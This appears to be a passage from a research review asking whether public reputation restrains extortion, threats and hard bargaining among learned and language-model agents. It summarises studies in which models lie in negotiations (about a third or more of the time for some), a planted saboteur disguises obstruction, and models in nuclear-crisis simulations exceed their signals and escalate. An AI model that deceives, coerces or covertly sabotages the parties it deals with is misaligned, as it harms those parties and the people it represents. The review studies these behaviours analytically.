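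The record also has to contain enough information to reveal extortion. An extortioner whose partners always cooperate helps in five rounds out of seven, so its image score rises by three points every seven rounds. Agents that refuse only partners with negative scores would accept it. A log of both players' moves would show that it also defects against cooperators. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) presents a method for recognising extortion in such a log. In its tournament of 204 strategies, the sophisticated ones recognised extortion and adapted to it.

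A record of an extortioner's past play may make extortion worse for partners that cannot leave. The students in Xu and colleagues' study needed hundreds of rounds to learn that cooperating was in their interest. A partner that could read in advance that the extortioner never relents might give in at once, as opponents of stubborn types do in bargaining models.

Information about partners could also prevent extortion from turning into cooperation. When Weis and colleagues told their agents at the start of each game which fixed strategy they faced, or that they faced another learner, the agents ended in mutual defection. They no longer had to work out how to respond during the game, so they did not develop the adaptability that had made agents without this information open to influence. A public record would usually reveal less, and these agents could not leave their partners, so the result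 only suggests that reputation systems might have the same effect.

No experiment appears to have tested learned extortioners against partners that can read a public record and leave. Jung and colleagues came closest, but they tested extortion and reputation separately. In their reputation test, models played a single round with a stranger whose score ranged from −5 to 5. The reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and the other models 37 points more often. Leung and Turrini's learners could leave their partners, but none of the partners was trained to extort. An experiment combining the two designs would train a shaper among learners, varying both whether there is a public record and whether the learners can leave. If the calculation above is right, the shaper should stop extorting once enough informed partners leave,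 but a public record could help it extort partners sooner if they cannot leave.

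## Whether reputation restrains threats and hard bargaining between learned agents

In the prisoner's dilemma, partners defect against an agent with a record of bad conduct, but in the game of chicken they yield to it. Experiments in which reputation produced cooperation therefore can't show whether it would restrain an agent that makes threats or extreme demands. A direct test needs agents that can apply such pressure, a record of their conduct, repeated meetings and a way for victims to leave. Most experiments with learned agents have only one or two of these features.

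### Learners that divide a sum of money

In Nowak and colleagues' simulations of the ultimatum game, offers rose to nearly half the total once proposers could learn which low offers a responder had accepted. In *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game*, which reports an experiment first published in 2008, de Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls (2014) object that reputation does not by itself favour high offers. Suppose every agent offers and accepts the same share s and plays both roles equally often. Each agent gets 1 − s as proposer and s as responder, which averages one half whatever s is, so a population that agrees on 10% does as well as one that agrees on 50%.

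That is true of whole populations, but Nowak and colleagues' argument is about a single agent. If proposers know that an agent refuses low offers, they offer it more, so it can gain from a reputation for firmness even if the population does not.

The experiment did not test this kind of reputation. Agents in groups of 10 to 10,000 learned what to offer and accept, and each played only with its neighbours in a network. Responders truthfully reported the offers they received, and the reports spread a few steps through a second network. Agents used the reports to choose generous neighbours to play with, but not to decide what to offer. Reputation made no significant difference. Even in groups of 50, only about a quarter of the reports an agent received were about its own neighbours, so it usually had to assume that a neighbour was average.

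Letting agents replace a neighbour that had treated them badly worked much better, raising agreement from about 65% of games to more than 80%. Adding reputation doubled the number of replacements but did not raise agreement further. Letting agents sit out games backfired. They avoided anyone whose strategy differed from their own, so only about half of the games took place and they never learned to reach agreement with those agents.

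Agents in these games could reach unfair agreements. Unless some agents always played a fixed, human-like strategy, the learners drifted to the lowest possible offers. De Jong and colleagues attribute this drift to the learning method. When agents could change partners, having 10% of the population play the fixed strategy was enough to prevent it.

Learners can also reach fair splits without a reputation system. In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had two Q-learning agents play each other for 100 million rounds. Each agent could offer or insist on a low share, half or a high share. The agents mostly settled on half when they valued future rewards highly and forgot old experience slowly. Agents that forgot quickly or gave little weight to future rewards settled on the low share.

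A simple calculation shows why the future matters. Suppose a responder refuses a low share l once, and the proposer then offers half in every later round. The responder loses l now and gains 0.5 − l in each later round, so refusing pays if

γ ≥ 2l,

where γ is the discount factor. The threshold is 0.2 for a low offer of 10%, 0.5 for one of 25% and 0.9 for one of 45%. Zheng and colleagues' agents alternated roles, which makes the exact thresholds somewhat higher, but their results at γ = 0.9 follow the same pattern. Nearly all choices were fair when the low offer was 10%, about 80% when it was 25%, and about half when it was 45%.

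These agents used refusals to get half but rarely to get more. Early in training, when proposers were still choosing almost at random, responders that insisted on the high share made the fewest deals and soon dropped that demand. An agent that could never drop it might have done better, as a stubborn type can in bargaining theory, but all the agents in this experiment were learning.

### Bargaining between language models

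*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google DeepMind and university researchers, seems at first to show that hard bargaining benefits the bargainer. Groups of three players traded coloured chips for nine turns, and each player knew only its own valuation of the chips. The players were 216 people, two language models from 2024, and Bayesian agents, which estimate other players' valuations from the trades they accept and propose the trade with the highest expected gain.

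| Players | Share of the maximum total gain |
|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74–80% |
| People and GPT-4o | 54–69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% |

The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and the others often refused. The language models made concessions, sometimes offering up to five chips for each one they requested.

However, every group contained only one kind of player, so no Bayesian agent gained at the expense of a softer opponent. The Bayesian agents also bargained hard only when proposing. As responders, they accepted any trade that left them even slightly better off, and they assumed that others did the same. An opponent could exploit this assumption by refusing profitable trades, which would mislead them about its valuations and lead them to make better offers. Qian and colleagues warn that frequent refusals could hurt an agent when agents meet repeatedly or have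 reputations to protect, and that models that concede too easily are open to exploitation.

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, matched different models against each other in negotiations over job offers, prices and licences. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025. A language-model judge assessed the negotiators' honesty and reputations afterwards. GPT-5.2 had a lie rate of about 34% and Gemini 3 Pro about 40%, while xAI's models lied much less often. The negotiators' partners never saw these judgements, so a bad reputation had no consequences for liars or hard bargainers. The lying is a reason to want a reputation system in such negotiations, but the study didn't test whether one would work.

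Threats can also prevent a deal. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inter-Agent Influence* that when peers negotiated over scheduling a meeting, negotiations that ended without agreement largely offset the gains from coercion.

### When agents know who is blocking a deal

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing reputation against hard bargaining. Five parties negotiate a series of projects, each with five issues, and a deal needs four of the five votes. One party secretly wants no agreement and disguises its obstruction as principled bargaining. Some honest parties can also bargain hard, holding out for more than their minimum until convinced the others won't offer more. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini.

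After each negotiation, every agent privately gives each of the others a trust score between 0 and 1. The scores are all that it remembers in the next negotiation. In one version, the agent lists each party's good and bad acts, and a fixed rule turns the accumulated evidence, P good and N bad, into

trust = (P + 1) / (P + N + 2).

A party with no record scores 0.5, and one with P = 3 and N = 1 scores 0.67. Older evidence gradually counts for less.

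The agents identified the saboteur within a few negotiations, but this alone did not significantly increase agreement. Agreement rose, by up to 23 percentage points, only when the prompt explained how to use the trust scores.

The voting rule may be part of the reason. If the saboteur always votes no, the other four must all vote yes for a deal to pass. Recognising the saboteur lets them ignore its objections, but it does not make an honest hard bargainer lower its demands. The parties also could not expel the saboteur or negotiate with someone else, so they had no way to use their trust scores to choose partners.

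A higher agreement rate is not always an improvement. Without trust scores or a reasoning step, GPT-5.4 Mini reached a deal in 99.5% of negotiations, but in about two thirds of cases at least one party accepted a deal that was worse for it than no agreement. Such an agent needs to refuse deals more often, whether or not it trusts the others.

### One threatening agent in a shared fishery

In *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025), four agents running on GPT-4.1 mini share a fish stock for up to 12 months. The researchers instructed one of the four to take 25 units every month and to threaten to empty the stock if anyone objected. They scored each group's health by how long the fish lasted, how much the agents caught, how equally they shared the catch and how often they overfished. The score fell from 100% without the threatening agent to 20% with it. It fell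 by about as much when the agents instead shared a pasture or polluted a common resource.

The threats may have caused little of this damage. Cooperative agents caught an average of 10 units a month, so an agent that takes 25 harms the group even if its threats have no effect. In the same experiments, an agent that was openly greedy but made no threats destroyed the stock faster. The threatening agent followed a script, so it could not learn whether its threats worked. The other agents had no reputation system and could not exclude it.

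Another scripted agent used a threat to protect the fish stock. In one plan, it warned that if anyone took more than eight units, it would take 40 units a month from then on. Of the six kinds of uncooperative agent, this punishing kind let the fish last longest, because it fished moderately until someone else broke the limit. A record that only counted threats would make it look as bad as the bully. To tell the two apart, other agents would need to know what each one demanded.

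### A game that ends with the first attack

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, ran 320 games in which agents repeatedly chose to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. All the agents in a game used the same model, which was GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet or Gemini. They did not know how long the game could last, except in one version where the prompt said ten periods.

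| Version | Games that ended in an attack | Attacks in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Two players | 65% | 51 of 52 |
| Three players | 81% | 59 of 65 |
| Two players, known end | 100% | 60 of 80 |
| Two players, public messages | 42.5% | 33 of 34 |

Across all versions of the game, 96% of GPT-5's games ended in an attack, compared with 32.5% of Claude Sonnet's. Claude Sonnet never attacked in the basic game or the version with public messages, but all of its games with a known end ended in an attack.

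This game ranks outcomes in the same order as the prisoner's dilemma, despite its military vocabulary. A player that expects an attack does best to attack too, so a reputation for aggression would not make anyone yield. The game also ends before anyone could respond to an attack, so an agent can't build a record of aggression. The results are therefore better evidence about cooperation than about coercion. Knowing when the game will end also has the effect that the theory of cooperation predicts.

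Chupilkin concludes that messages reduce conflict by letting agents signal and reciprocate. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because nearly all of the reduction was in first-period attacks, which fell from 51 to 33. Agents could read a message only in the period after it was sent, so in the first period they had not yet read anything from the other player. Perhaps they expected messages to help later, or the prompt's mention of communication made them more peaceful.

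### Signals and actions in simulated nuclear crises

Threats play a much larger part in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), where three models from 2025, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, act as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

On every turn, each model assesses its opponent, predicts the opponent's next action, announces its own intention and then privately chooses what to do. Both sides choose at the same time, from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. A model remembers its opponent's recent behaviour best, but it also retains the largest gaps between the opponent's announcements and actions. The software sometimes replaces a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the affected player is told it was an accident.

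The models kept track of whether their opponents' actions matched their signals. Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had signaled 72% to 75% of the time, and opponents rated each highly credible in about half of their assessments. Gemini did what it had signaled only half the time, and opponents rated it highly credible in 21% of assessments.

Payne reports that Claude built trust when the stakes were low and then went beyond its signals when they were high:

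| Claude's action | Matched its signal | Milder than its signal | More aggressive than its signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low escalation | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Medium escalation | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High escalation | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Opponents failed to adapt to this pattern, although they had the record in memory. But the table does not show that Claude planned the pattern, because it groups turns by how aggressive the action was, and a model that strayed from its signals at random would also tend to exceed them on its most aggressive turns. Claude seems to admit to the strategy in a passage Payne quotes, but there it describes going beyond the action it expected from its opponent, not beyond its own signal.

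GPT-5.2 had a reputation for restraint, and opponents took advantage of it. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models, while Claude won all six. With a deadline, GPT-5.2 won six of eight. In one of these games it held back for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 usually did less than it announced. GPT-5.2 had announced the campaign it chose that turn, so the surprise came from a sudden change in its behaviour rather than a false signal.

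These results somewhat support the view that a reputation for toughness benefits an agent, at least when the opponent can't leave. But they come from very few games, and the deadlines came with different crisis scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the scenario.

Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, and after 18% of those in which nuclear weapons were used. In the few cases where deterrence worked, the threatening side had already shown that it would follow through. This fits the theory that a record of carrying out threats makes later ones more effective. Measuring the effect of the threats would also require knowing how often opponents de-escalated after milder actions.

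Concern for reputation may have prevented compromise. The models never chose any of the eight concession options, even when they were losing. In one game between two copies of Claude, one wrote that backing down would show every rival worldwide that pressure worked, then escalated sharply. The simulation had no other rivals, although some scenarios described allies and other powers watching. In *SCARCE* (2026), coding agents also consider during negotiations how others will later interpret their decisions.

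Payne also concludes that high credibility on both sides can speed up conflict, and bases this on a game that two copies of Claude finished in seven turns. But two copies of GPT-5.2, which were just as credible, played for the full 40 turns. Each pair played only one game, so the difference could be due to the models, the scenario or chance.

### The missing combination

The table shows which of the conditions for a direct test each experiment met.

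| | Pressure agents could apply | Record open to new partners | Repeated play | Could change partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Jong and colleagues | Refusing offers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zheng and colleagues | Refusing offers | No | Yes | No |
| Qian and colleagues | Demanding trades | No | Within one game | No |
| Zhu, Cui and colleagues | Hard bargaining | No | No | No |
| Sarker and colleagues | Hard bargaining, blocking deals | No | Yes | No |
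| Kulshreshtha and colleagues | Threatening to empty the stock | No | Yes | No |
| Chupilkin | Attacking | No | Until the first attack | No |
| Payne | Nuclear threats and attacks | No | Yes | No |

No study found so far combines threats by learned agents with a record of those threats that potential new partners can read, or with the option for victims to leave for another partner. De Jong and colleagues gave learned agents a public record and a choice of partners, but the record showed how much proposers offered, and no agent made threats.

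The trained extortioners and Diplomacy deviators did not face outsiders that could read their record and avoid them either.

The experiment suggested for extortioners, which separately varies whether agents can see a partner's record and whether they can leave, could also be used to study threats. In the game of chicken, a visible record should help a tough agent if its partners cannot leave and hurt it if enough of them can.

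### Making threats less harmful

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, study a way to limit the harm from threats that are carried out, without relying on avoiding or punishing bullies. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless his agent withdraws from a market. Bob can give the agent a *surrogate goal*, so that it cares as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about stopping the adverts. Alice can then make the same demand by threatening to burn the money, and Bob loses nothing if the agent refuses and she carries out that threat.

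For example, if Bob's agent refuses 40% of threats and the adverts would do $500 of damage, he loses $500 each time Alice carries out a threat, or an average of $200 for every threat she makes. He avoids this loss if Alice switches to burning money. Bob still loses whatever his agent concedes when it gives in to the other 60% of threats, so a surrogate goal makes threats less harmful without making them less profitable.

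The agent has to respond to both threats in the same way. If it gave in less often to the threat of burning money, Alice would go back to the adverts, and if it gave in more often, Bob would lose more than before. Even with identical responses, Alice has no reason to prefer burning money, so Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that Bob could also make his agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat.

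They tested four ways of giving language models a surrogate goal on 101 written scenarios, using models from 2023 and 2024 such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Simply explaining the goal in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked much better, and so did a three-step procedure:

1. The model checks whether the scenario contains a threat against the surrogate goal.
2. If it does, the model rewrites it as the equivalent ordinary threat.
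3. In a fresh context, the model responds to the rewritten threat without seeing the original.

In a fourth method, the researchers fine-tuned a model for the rewriting step. The three-step approach had the fewest side effects on how models behaved when nobody was threatening them.

In early tests, even strong models often gave in as readily to threats that could not hurt them as to real ones, so the researchers added instructions against doing so.

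The experiments had no agent in Alice's position, so they do not show whether a threatening agent would switch to burning money. To switch, Alice would need to believe that Bob's agent treats the two threats alike. A public record of how the agent had responded to both kinds of threat could convince her, but other agents would also learn from it how often their threats would succeed.
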